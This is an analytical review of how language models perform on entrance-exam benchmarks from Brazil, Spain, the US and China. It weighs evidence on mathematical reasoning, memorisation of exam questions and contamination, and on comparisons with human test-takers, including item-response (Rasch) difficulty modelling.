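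### Mathematical reasoning and knowledge of Brazil in BLUEX

*BLUEX* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,095 multiple-choice questions that the University of São Paulo (USP) and the University of Campinas (UNICAMP) set between 2018 and 2023. It labels each question by what it requires, such as mathematical reasoning, understanding an image, or knowledge specific to Brazil, including its history, literature, geography and culture. A question can have several labels. The 383 questions labelled as requiring mathematical reasoning include some from other subjects, since only 158 questions are classed as mathematics.

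The models could read only text, so the researchers excluded every question with an image, leaving 638 questions. Each prompt included one solved example from another year's exam. This table shows the percentage accuracy of six of the 14 models.

| Model | Mathematical reasoning (188 items) | Knowledge of Brazil (89 items) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 44.7 | 85.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.7 | 76.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | 27.1 | 65.2 |
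| Sabiá 65B | 23.9 | 77.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| Sabiá 7B | 25.0 | 55.1 |
| Random guessing | 22.3 | 22.8 |

Every model except GPT-4 scored close to chance on mathematical reasoning, between 17% and 28%. Even GPT-4's score fell to 29% after correction for guessing, compared with 81% for its knowledge of Brazil.

The two Sabiá models, made by training Meta's LLaMA models further on Portuguese text, show how much scores on questions about Brazil depend on training data. Compared with the original models, the 7B version answered 27 more of the 89 questions about Brazil correctly and the 65B version 11 more, but neither improved on mathematical reasoning. This fits the idea that questions about Brazil rely mostly on recall. However, the 7B version also improved on the benchmark as a whole, from 25.5% to 46.6%, so it may simply have become better at reading Portuguese.

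The mathematics scores may be low partly because Almeida and colleagues did not ask for written working. They suggest that it might help, since an earlier study found that it improved GPT-4's results on ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. In *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024) limited GPT-4 to a single token per answer, as in the Swedish study, and it got only 23% of the ENEM mathematics questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

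### Questions that people answered and models did not

University applicants averaged 52.1% on the exams in BLUEX, and the cut-off for medicine, the most competitive course, averaged 86.3%. GPT-4 scored 74.8%, between the two, but the human figures cover whole exams, including the questions with images. The universities also don't split their figures by question label, so nobody can calculate the gap between people and GPT-4 on mathematical reasoning or knowledge of Brazil.

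Excluding questions with images removed 51% of the mathematical-reasoning questions but only 33% of those about Brazil. As a result, the share of mathematical-reasoning questions fell from 35% of the full set to 29% of the questions the models answered. Restoring the original share would lower GPT-4's overall accuracy only slightly, to about 72.5%, if questions with images were no harder than the others.

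But later models did do worse on questions with images. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) added two more years of exams and replaced the images with written descriptions, which brought the number of usable questions to 1,422. GPT-4o correctly answered 81% of the questions without images, and 72% of those with images when it was given descriptions written with the question in view. It scored 77% overall, so testing it only on questions without images would have raised its score by about four points. Applicants may also do worse on questions with images, so the effect on the gap between the model and applicants is unknown.

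GPT-4o answered 68% of the questions with images correctly even without the image or a description of it. Many of these questions evidently contain enough text to answer them, or at least to rule out some options.

The descriptions let models attempt nearly the same exams as the applicants. The larger models scored high enough to enter about 90% of the courses at both universities, though most fell short of the highest cut-off.

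### Alvorada-Bench and the effect of reasoning

*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on 4,515 questions from exams held between 1981 and 2025. The questions come from ENEM, the USP and UNICAMP entrance exams, and the exams of two engineering institutes, ITA and IME. A language model filtered out questions that needed an image.

Godoy used three prompts: a plain one, one that asked the model to act as a top Brazilian student, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. All three allowed only a short structured reply: the answer letter, then ratings of difficulty and confidence and a label for the type of thinking required. Ordinary models therefore had no room to write out their working, even when asked to think in steps. Unsurprisingly, the choice of prompt changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.6 points. Reasoning models could still work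 through a problem before they replied.

Models averaged 93.9% in human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics. Mathematics was no longer a weakness for o3, which scored 93.8% in the subject and 94.5% in natural sciences. The reasoning model DeepSeek Reasoner scored 93.7% in mathematics.

Newer models did not always score higher. Across the whole benchmark, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, scored 91.5%. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, scored 75.0%, barely above the 73.6% of GPT-4o from May 2024. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from reasoning before answering, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 also scored ten points higher than Claude 3 Opus. Godoy does not specify whether Opus 4's optional reasoning mode was on.

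Models averaged 86% on ENEM and UNICAMP questions, 68% on ITA and 61% on IME. ITA and IME, the engineering exams, are harder and also involve more calculation, so these averages can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject.

Godoy also divided the results by type of thinking. Models averaged 92.4% on questions that required remembering and 69.7% on those that required applying knowledge. However, each model assigned these labels in the same reply as its answer, so the "apply" questions could differ between models, and a model's label might have depended on how easy it found the question.

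### The human baseline for ENEM 2024

More than 4 million students took ENEM in 2024, according to Godoy. All 20 models scored above the human baseline in languages, humanities and natural sciences. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored below that baseline in mathematics. The o3 model scored 100% in languages and at least 94% in every other area.

Godoy took the human baseline from Locatelli and colleagues, whose data come from ENEM 2022. Godoy therefore appears to compare models' answers to the 2024 questions with people's answers to the 2022 questions.

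The two sides also differ in how they treat images, and this affects mathematics most. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) reports that 62.5% of ENEM's mathematics questions from 2017 to 2022 used a visual, such as a diagram or table, compared with 12.7% in human sciences. If the 2024 exam was similar, a filter that removed every question with a visual would have left only about 17 of its 45 mathematics questions, and a single mistake on 17 questions gives a score of 94%.

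| Study | What the human scores cover | What the models answered |
|---|---|---|
| Almeida and colleagues | Whole USP and UNICAMP exams | Questions without images |
| *BLUEX Revisited* | Admission cut-offs for whole exams | All questions, with descriptions of images |
| Locatelli and colleagues | Valid ENEM 2022 questions | The same exam, with image descriptions for visually impaired candidates |
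| Godoy | Baseline from the 2022 study above | ENEM 2024 questions that need no image |

Locatelli and colleagues published the human scores as average percentages for eight socioeconomic levels, with mathematics ranging from 27% at the lowest level to 68% at the highest. These scores also have a problem: all 32 subject scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, with the decimals of the percentages cut off, which would almost never happen with averages over thousands of students. In mathematics, for example, 27%, 31% and 38% match 12, 14 and 17 correct answers out of 44.

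The pattern would make sense if the researchers had counted the questions on which each group's most common answer was correct. If 60% of students answered each question correctly, the average score would be 60%, but the most common answer would always be right, giving a score of 100%. Such a baseline would probably overstate the average student's score in languages and humanities, where most questions are easier, and so understate the models' lead. In mathematics it could be too high or too low, so GPT-4.1 nano's shortfall there is uncertain.

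The Brazilian government publishes each ENEM candidate's anonymised answers, so researchers could avoid most of these problems by calculating human accuracy on the same questions that the models answered.

### Comparing 2023 with 2025

The increase from GPT-4's 44.7% to o3's 93.8% is too large to dismiss, but the scores come from different benchmarks, and no model appears in both. BLUEX's mathematical-reasoning label includes questions from other subjects, while Alvorada-Bench groups questions by subject. Alvorada-Bench also has no label for knowledge of Brazil, and its human sciences questions are not limited to Brazil. The human test-takers differ too, since applicants to two selective universities are not typical of everyone who takes ENEM.

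The two benchmarks show that conclusions about question types can quickly go out of date. In 2023, models that did well on questions about Brazil could answer very few that needed calculation. By August 2025 this was still broadly true of some models, but not of the best ones. The gap had depended on how the earlier models were trained and how they had to answer, and was not a lasting limit on language models. Running GPT-4 and o3 on the same questions, with and without written working, would show how much the training and the answer format each mattered.

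### What is left to measure in 2026

The closest follow-up, *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), uses the same labels as the original BLUEX but asks for written answers. It tested 21 models on 880 question parts from the second stage of the USP and UNICAMP exams. The Brazilian model Sabiá-4 split each official answer into criteria and checked which ones each response met. A response that met two of three criteria earned 6.67 out of 10.

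The average scores out of 10 were 7.52 for mathematical reasoning and 8.30 for knowledge of Brazil. This gap equals about 8 points out of 100, compared with 41 for GPT-4 in 2023, though partial credit makes the two gaps hard to compare. Some models still had large differences between subjects, as these scores out of 100 show.

| Model | Mathematics | History | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6 | 55.5 | 24.9 |
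| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 85.1 | 3.0 |
| Sabiá-4 | 79.7 | 89.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.7 | 92.2 | 5.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B are about the same size, so a small model need not be much weaker in mathematics than in history. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest overall score, and its remaining 5.5-point difference may come partly from the marking. Santos and colleagues point out that one slip in algebra can make the whole answer wrong, while a partly correct argument can still meet most of the criteria. In a sample of 200 judgements, two human markers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time, but Sabiá-4 agreed with them only 89.5% and 87.0% of the time. Sabiá-4 also marked its own answers, which scored 8.60 overall.

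The models received written descriptions of the images from a Gemini model that could see the question, so the descriptions might have included part of the solution. The earlier results are somewhat reassuring, because GPT-4o did no better with descriptions written with the question in view than with ones based on the image alone. The benchmark has no human scores for the written answers, so it cannot show a gap between people and models.

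The best models score close to the maximum on multiple-choice exams. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 13 recent Brazilian exams, including ENEM. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0%. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% when it answered at once and 92.9% with a high level of reasoning, making about 40% fewer errors. The error rate can therefore show the effect of reasoning even when accuracy has little room to rise, but the report does not break down errors by question type.

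If a model's true accuracy were 95% in mathematics and 97% in history, a benchmark would need about 770 questions in each subject for the difference to be twice its standard error. ENEM has 45 questions per subject area each year. Alvorada-Bench, with 759 mathematics and 1,275 human sciences questions, is about large enough.

Mistakes in exam questions also matter more when scores are close to the maximum. *Enem 2026* (Dias, 2026) reports that Brazil's exam authority cancelled an ENEM mathematics question about a football championship in November 2026 because the numbers of goals scored and conceded did not match. One faulty question out of 45 is worth 2.2 percentage points, about the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in the Sabiá-4 report.

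## Spanish and medical exams: testing for remembered questions

Researchers have tested whether models remember exam questions from their training data by replacing the correct option, rewording the question, or hiding part of it and asking the model to fill the gap. But these changes can also affect a model's answers to questions it has never seen. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct options, and models lost about half of their accuracy on average, even on unpublished questions.

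### Replacing the correct option

Sánchez Salido and colleagues put "none of the other answers" in place of the correct option, which made it the new correct answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, made the same kind of change and used a question about the chemical symbol for gold to explain it:

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | Au (correct) | None of the above (correct) |
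| B | Ag | Ag |
| C | Fe | Fe |
| D | Cu | Cu |

"Gold" and "Au" often occur together in training text, but nothing there links gold to "none of the above". Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that a model therefore cannot answer from memory alone and has to understand the question to reject the other options. However, anyone who remembers that the symbol is Au can see that it is missing. Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" may defeat a model that relies only on word associations, but it does not separate recall from rule application. It may also miss some item memorisation, because a model that has memorised only the answer's letter will still be right if the new option keeps that letter.

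The researchers used two sets of questions, each in English and Spanish. MMLU is a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Of its questions, 13,346 were suitable for the change. UNED-Access 2024 has 1,003 unpublished questions in 11 subjects at university-entrance level, of which 950 were suitable. The researchers asked the models for only the letter of the answer. This table shows percentage accuracy in each set's original language.

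| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | UNED-Access, before | UNED-Access, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 93 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 77 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 84 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 89 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 30 | 77 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 68 | 10 |
| **Average of 16 models** | **66** | **30** | **69** | **38** |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, had the smallest drops in accuracy among the stronger models. The paper gives each drop as a percentage of the original accuracy, so Claude's fall of 46 points on MMLU is a 53% drop. The average drop was 57% on MMLU in English and 50% on UNED-Access in Spanish. Percentage drops can mislead for weak models. Llama 2 7B had a smaller percentage drop on MMLU than GPT-4o, but only because its accuracy fell from 40% to 29%, not far above the 25% expected from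 guessing.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute the larger drop on MMLU to contamination, since models are more likely to have seen public questions. Even if they are right, contamination explains only about 7 of the 57 percentage points, because scores also fell by about 50 points on questions that the models had probably never seen. The two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, which could explain some of the 7-point difference.

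The researchers also expected larger drops in each test's original language, because models are less likely to have seen the translations. The paper's abstract reports this pattern, but the average drops were slightly larger in translation. On MMLU, originally in English, the drop was 57% in English and 58% in Spanish. On UNED-Access, originally in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English. The comparison by language is therefore not evidence of memorisation.

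### Differences between subjects

For each subject, Sánchez Salido and colleagues report a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which they calculate with the same formula as the correction for guessing. These are two models' scores on some of the Spanish questions, as percentages corrected for guessing.

| Subject | o3-mini, before | o3-mini, after | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
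| Mathematics | 100 | 98 | 51 | 34 |
| Biology | 96 | 91 | 97 | 93 |
| Biochemistry | 100 | 89 | 100 | 92 |
| Economics | 92 | 82 | 90 | 65 |
| Spanish language | 82 | 43 | 74 | 40 |
| Literature | 56 | 8 | 81 | 18 |

The near-perfect mathematics scores of o3-mini fit the idea that the change does little harm to a model that can work out the answer. But biology and biochemistry questions at this level presumably depend heavily on remembered facts, and both models did well on them too. If the test exposed reliance on recall, scores in these two subjects should have been among the worst affected.

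A better explanation may be how clearly wrong the remaining options are. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for exam writers, warns against using "none of the above" in questions of judgement, where options are not absolutely true or false. Literature probably has more such questions than biochemistry. Tam and colleagues found a similar pattern in 28 models, with accuracy falling by about a fifth in high-school and college mathematics but by two-thirds in business ethics.

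In some questions, replacing the correct option with "none of the above" makes a wrong option reasonable. One question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and the correct option is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" becomes a sensible choice, because it is the stage just before. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions, and judged that only about half to three-quarters of MMLU's questions were suitable, depending on the field. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept about 95%, because their automatic filter looked only for existing options such as "all of the above". Some of the drop in scores they found probably comes from questions that the change made ambiguous.

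### People also find these questions harder

Exam researchers have long debated whether to use "none of the above" as an answer option. When it is correct, test-takers cannot recognise the right answer in the list, so they have to recall it or rule out every other option.

In *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, Klapproth (2025) measured the effect on 128 university students in Germany. One of the 30 questions on politics and history asked for the official names of the two German states after the Second World War. In the ordinary version, students could recognise "Federal Republic of Germany and German Democratic Republic". In the changed version, they had to notice that these names were missing and reject "East and West Germany".

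Klapproth randomly assigned students to one of three versions of the test. Students got 75% right with ordinary options. They got 49% right when "none of the above" was correct in 20 questions and wrong in ten, and 44% when it was correct in ten and wrong in 20. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, these averages imply that students got about 54% right where "none of the above" was correct and 39% where it was wrong. In the version where it was mostly wrong, more than half of students' wrong answers were "none of the above".

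Other studies also found that questions were harder with "none of the above" as an option, but the size of the effect varied. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which average student scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* describes a study of 20 college-level tests in which questions with this option were only slightly harder on average. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of idealised tests, found such questions harder than equivalent ordinary ones.

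The scores of the 28 models tested by Tam and colleagues fell from 73.8% to 35.0%, although the models were prompted to think step by step. The relative drop was 53%, compared with 32% in the student experiment that Tam and colleagues cite. But the two experiments used different questions, so the figures do not show how much of the models' drop was specific to models.

### Models that avoid the option

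Models also seem to avoid choosing "none of the other answers", a habit the German students did not share. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% after the change, when random guessing would have earned 25%. Losing access to remembered answers should not by itself have pushed its score below guessing, so it must have been avoiding that option.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues reply that exams often include this option but seldom make it the correct one, so a model that relies on patterns from its training will avoid it. They therefore count scores below chance as evidence of memorisation. But knowing that an option is rarely correct is different from remembering a particular question. A student who has taken many exams might learn the same habit. The researchers suggest that future studies compare people's performance on such questions, because their own study has no human scores.

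An experiment by Tam and colleagues suggests that the habit accounts for much of the drop. They trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions that included "none of the above" as an option and were separate from the test questions. The next table shows the model's percentage accuracy before and after training with the more successful of their two methods.

| Test questions | Before training | After training |
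|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary options | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| "None of the above" correct | 28.5 | 57.7 |
| "None of the above" wrong | 64.1 | 54.7 |

Training doubled the model's accuracy on questions where "none of the above" was correct, reduced it where that option was wrong, and barely changed its ordinary score. The model seems mainly to have learned to choose "none of the above" more often. A large drop in accuracy on changed questions can therefore disappear without the model learning more about the subjects.

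*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests a related explanation. A model that compares the options and picks the best available one will do well on ordinary questions but fail when all the specific answers are wrong. Most models in that study scored no more than 48.5% after the same change.

Newer models do not always avoid "none of the above". In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose it 93% to 100% of the time when it was correct and the other options came from unrelated questions, but only 7% to 37% of the time when the other options came from a dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases. The result of this kind of test therefore depends heavily on which wrong options are used.

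### Three signs of contamination in MMLU

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used three other tests to look for MMLU contamination in six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Questions | Possible sign of contamination | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Web search | 513 | Question and answer appear online | 13.8% of questions |
| Rewording | 100 others | Models do worse after the wording changes | 7.0-point average drop |
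| Filling gaps | The same 513 | Model restores a hidden word or most of a hidden option | 72.5% of questions, on average |

In the first test, the researchers searched the web for the opening of each question and checked extracts from the top five results. They flagged a question if the extracts contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and its correct answer, word for word. The test did not involve a model, so it cannot show that a model has learned the question. A matching page might have appeared after a model's training ended. The search could also have missed copies, and training data can include text that no search engine finds.

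The results for individual subjects are very imprecise. The audit highlights philosophy, with 66.7% of questions flagged, but that is six of nine questions.

The second test checked whether models depended on familiar wording. GPT-4o rewrote each question in two ways, once as a plain paraphrase and once with indirect descriptions of important people or things instead of their names. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The indirect versions might also be harder for a person who had never seen the originals, because the test-taker has to work out what each description refers to.

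The size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by subject gives an average of 11.5 points instead of 7.0. The difference probably comes from mistakes in two of the original scores. Every other score in the breakdown by model matches a whole number of correct answers out of 96, but GPT-4o's 58.8% and GPT-4o-mini's 52.9% do not. They would fit 10 and 9 correct answers out of 17, which is roughly the number of questions in one subject.

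Reddy M and Karmakar also argue that the drops match the web search results, because the largest drops were in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each. But they compare law with accounting, and ethics with philosophy and a separate subject called moral disputes. Ethics is also part of the humanities, which had the lowest share of flagged questions of the broader fields (10.3%). Science and technology subjects had the highest share (18.1%), but mathematics fell by only 5.1 points.

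In the third test, models had to restore missing text. One task hid a wrong option and told the model which option was correct. The model passed if its answer contained at least half of the original's words or word pieces. The other task hid the longest word in the question, which the model had to supply exactly. Passing either task counted as a sign of memorisation.

The audit compares the results with random guessing, which would almost never succeed, but a test-taker can often infer missing text. Most readers could fill the gap in "What is the ___ symbol for gold?" A hidden option can be just as easy to infer. In MMLU's moral scenarios, the test-taker judges whether each of two actions is wrong, and the four options are always the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". Anyone who sees three of them can write the fourth. Without running the same test on new questions, nobody can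 tell how many of the 72.5% were inferred.

DeepSeek-R1's results are also hard to believe. It restored most of the hidden option in 76.6% of cases, the highest rate of any model, but never restored an option or a word exactly. It got only 29% of the original questions right in the rewording test. Reddy M and Karmakar think it has stored the ideas behind the questions without their exact wording. A simpler possibility is that the scoring program misread its replies, because a long response could share many words with the hidden option but would never match it exactly.

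The three figures differ because one measures whether text is on the web, another whether wording affects accuracy, and the third whether a model can predict missing text.

### Contamination and its effect on scores

A contaminated question raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. Suppose that a model's accuracy is *A*, that a share *r* of the questions is contaminated, and that the model remembers every answer to those questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions is then

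(*A* − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

The audit uses an overall accuracy of 74%. If 13.8% of the questions were contaminated and all of those were answered correctly, accuracy on the rest would be 69.8%. Contamination would then have raised the score by about 4 points at most, if both groups of questions were equally hard.

Reddy M and Karmakar estimate a gain of 4.0 points, close to this maximum. They calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4, a fixed number that determines the size of the effect in advance. They did not compare accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions.

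The same formula shows that the 72.5% figure cannot be the share of questions whose answers a model remembered. A model that remembered 72.5% of the answers and scored 74% overall would have got only about 5% of the other questions right, far below chance. Many models must have restored missing text with little effect on their scores.

A more direct way to measure the effect of memorisation is to compare accuracy on questions that models seem to have memorised with accuracy on the others. However, the questions that seem memorised may also be easier, which would confound the comparison.

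### Reconstructing medical questions from their options

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) made this comparison in *From Small to Large*, using 2,576 medical questions. Half are clinical cases from MedQA-USMLE, a benchmark based on the American medical licensing exam. Another 1,000 are single-fact questions from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian entrance exams, and the rest are practice cases from MedBullets. The main analysis covers 12 models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers.

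Each model received only the four answer options and had to write the question they belonged to. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the new question tested the same knowledge as the original. Success rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

Some of these successes could be good guesses. Suppose the options are *scurvy*, *rickets*, *beriberi* and *pellagra*. A medical student might guess that the question asks which disease results from a lack of a particular vitamin. The student would not know which vitamin, but guessing vitamin C would be right about one time in four.

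The models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, whether they were given the answer options or had to write their own answer.

| Format | Reconstructed (%) | Not reconstructed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiple choice | 88.4 | 81.0 | 7.4 |
| Written answer, no options | 62.9 | 48.4 | 14.5 |

The odds of a correct answer are about 1.8 times as high for reconstructed questions, with or without the answer options. The difference in scores doubles without the options, but multiple-choice scores have less room to rise, and the doubling disappears on the log-odds scale. It therefore may not mean that memory matters more when models have no options to recognise.

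There is good evidence that the 7.4-point gap arises because reconstructed questions are easier. The researchers held difficulty constant by comparing models on the same question. If familiarity helped, models that could reconstruct a question should have answered it correctly more often than models that could not. They did so only slightly more often (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no relationship), and the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.43).

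This does not rule out memorisation entirely. If all 12 models had memorised a question, comparing them with one another would not reveal it. A model may also have seen a question it fails to reconstruct, and counting such questions as new would tend to hide a real relationship.

Even if memorisation caused the whole gap, it would have only a small effect on the average score. The models got 82.3% of all the questions right and 81.0% of those they could not reconstruct, a difference of 1.3 points.

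Removing the options had a much larger effect, lowering average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9% although the medical content was unchanged. This 31-point loss is almost as large as the average 36-point loss on English MMLU in the "none of the others" test, which also removes the correct option. The questions, models and scoring were different, but the similarity suggests that losing the chance to recognise the answer could explain much of the MMLU drop.

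### Larger models and the comparison with experts

Larger models reconstructed more questions than smaller ones from the same developer, by 7.2 points on average. They also answered more multiple-choice questions correctly. To check whether familiar questions explained this advantage, Nananukul and Kejriwal looked at the questions that only the larger model in each pair got right. The larger models reconstructed these questions less often than questions in general, by 6.5 points.

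That finding is only weak evidence against memorisation as the source of their advantage, because questions that a smaller model gets wrong tend to be hard, and hard questions are also harder to reconstruct. The accuracy gap between reconstructed and other questions was also smaller for the larger models, averaging 5.7 points against 9.1 for the smaller ones. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, because the best models got about 88% of the unreconstructed questions right.

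The study also includes human scores from earlier research. The best models beat experts by 7.7 points on MedQA-USMLE (94.7% against 87.0%), where the clinical cases require several steps, but trailed them by 6.2 points on MedMCQA (83.8% against 90.0%), which asks for single facts. One would expect the opposite if models did best where memory was enough.

Faulty questions may account for part of the shortfall on MedMCQA. MedMCQA supplied 48 of the 107 questions that all 12 models missed across the study's four benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the official answers to those 107 questions and found 65 of them wrong, outdated or open to dispute. The human and model scores also come from separate studies, so comparing them cannot establish which type of question suits models better.

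### Details that knowledge cannot supply

A test can distinguish memory of an exam question from knowledge of the subject only if it asks for something that a person who knew the subject could not work out. Such a person could give the symbol for gold or the missing fourth combination in a moral scenario, but would be much less likely to produce the exact wording of a long clinical case.

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each model the first half of each of 180 medical questions and asked it to finish the text, sometimes naming the dataset and sometimes saying only that it was a medical exam question. A model that had memorised the dataset might do better with the dataset's name as a cue. On a scale of textual similarity from 0 to 100, the completions averaged 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Nearly word-for-word matches made up 10 of 2,160 completions with the name and 4 of 2,160 without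 it. The researchers found no sign that models had memorised the text verbatim, though a model could still remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

They also used two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 to check 120 of the successful reconstructions. Both runs judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail that had to come from memory. This check is weaker because the prompt told the models to write the shortest possible question without inventing details about the patient.

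Rewording and "none of the others" measure how well a model handles a changed question. To look for item memorisation, researchers could apply the same change to old questions and to new ones of similar difficulty. The extra drop in scores on the old questions could then be evidence of memorisation. The comparison of MMLU with UNED-Access is the closest to this test, but the two sets were not matched for difficulty or subject. Testing models on an exam before anyone publishes the answers avoids the need to detect memorised questions afterwards.

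## The Chinese entrance exam: whether hard questions for students are hard for models

Language models' marks on the 2024 Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, were only weakly related to how hard the questions were supposed to be. Lei, Liang and colleagues concluded in *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) that a high exam score does not show human-like ability. If people and models find different questions hard, a score gap between two question types may depend on which questions the examiners chose. But Lei and colleagues did not measure difficulty from students' answers, and studies that did have had more mixed results.

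### New questions and blind marking

The people who write the Gaokao spend two months in a sealed environment, so the questions stay secret until the exam. Lei and colleagues collected the June 2024 papers when the exam ended and tested only models released before it. These included OpenAI's GPT-4o and downloadable models such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B.

The benchmark covers whole papers, including essays and worked solutions. Fifty-four teachers experienced in marking the Gaokao graded the written answers without knowing that AI had produced them. At least three teachers marked each question, and the final mark was the average. The teachers could not judge handwriting, and the researchers thought this might shift essay marks by a point or two.

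The questions were new, so no model could have memorised them with their answers, but a model could still have been trained on similar ones. The researchers built one of the models, WQX, by training a 20-billion-parameter model on 17.5 million exam questions from websites and books. On one set of papers with science subjects, WQX scored 468.5 out of 750, slightly more than GPT-4o's 467.

WQX also got 84.9% on GaokaoBench, a benchmark of past Gaokao questions, but only 62% of the marks on the new papers. Its training data may have contained some of the past questions. The new papers also required more long written answers, so the difference does not measure memorisation.

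### The Rasch model

To compare the models with people, Lei and colleagues used the Rasch model. If θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, the probability *P* of a correct answer is:

*P* = e^(θ − *b*)/(1 + e^(θ − *b*))

Ability (θ) and difficulty (*b*) are on the same scale, and θ − *b* is the log-odds of a correct answer. For a test-taker with an ability of 1, the probability of a correct answer is e/(1 + e), or 73%, on an easy item with a difficulty of 0. On a hard item with a difficulty of 2, it is e^(−1)/(1 + e^(−1)), or 27%.

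A stronger test-taker, with an ability of 2, has an 88% chance of answering the easy item correctly and a 50% chance on the hard one. Both people do better on the easy item. The Rasch model assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone, but this might not hold for language models.

### A poor fit

The Rasch curve fitted the models' marks badly, with an R² of about −0.23. This statistic compares the curve's errors with those of a much simpler prediction, the average mark for every question:

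R² = 1 − (squared errors of the curve)/(squared errors of the average)

A perfect curve has an R² of 1, and a curve that predicts no better than the average has an R² of 0. This curve's R² was −0.23, which means its total squared error was 23% larger than if the average had been used for every prediction.

Lei and colleagues also found only weak correlations between difficulty and marks within subjects, and marks varied widely among questions of similar difficulty. In one comparison, models did about as well on the last question of an exam paper as on the first, although the last was harder.

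Some of the mistakes were unlike those of a typical student. One model invented an ancient Chinese poem, and another copied out a whole passage when the question asked for a brief summary. Sometimes a model reached the right answer through wrong steps.

### What the poor fit can show

The difficulty ratings are the study's main weakness. Lei and colleagues combined experts' ratings with models' judgements about pairs of questions using Elo, a chess rating system in which each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The combined ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at up to 0.94, but this shows only that they matched expert opinion. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, note that experts' difficulty estimates tend to agree only moderately with students' results.

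The human curve was also theoretical, because Lei and colleagues did not fit the Rasch model to students' marks on the same questions. Students' marks might have matched these ratings poorly too.

Even a test-taker who followed the Rasch model exactly would have a low R² on items marked right or wrong. For the person with an ability of 1, on a test split equally between the easy and hard items above, predicting 50% for every item gives an average squared error of 0.25. Predicting 73% for the easy items and 27% for the hard ones gives 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, so R² is only 0.21. Partial marks on longer questions reduce this noise. The models' R² of −0.23 is still lower than 0.21, but a fair comparison is with a value well below 1.

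The formula also fixes how steeply the chance of success falls as difficulty rises. Ratings built from comparisons have no natural unit, so their scale may not match this slope. If a model's marks fall only slightly as the ratings rise, the fixed curve can predict them less accurately than a flat line.

A flat line can also come from high ability, since a test-taker who gets nearly everything right does about equally well on easy and hard questions. A pocket calculator, for example, adds five-digit numbers as reliably as one-digit numbers, so its results would fit a child's difficulty curve very badly.

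In mathematics, the 2024 models were far from that point, and their marks did depend on the kind of question. The next table shows three models' marks on some parts of the papers. In history, Qwen2-72B and WQX relied on companion models for questions with images.

| Part of the exam | Marks available | GPT-4o | Qwen2-72B | WQX |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, one correct option | 40 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
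| Mathematics, worked solutions | 77 | 22 | 18 | 26 |
| History, multiple choice | 48 | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| History, written answers | 52 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| English, reading | 37.5 | 37.5 | 35 | 37.5 |
| Chinese, quoting famous passages | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

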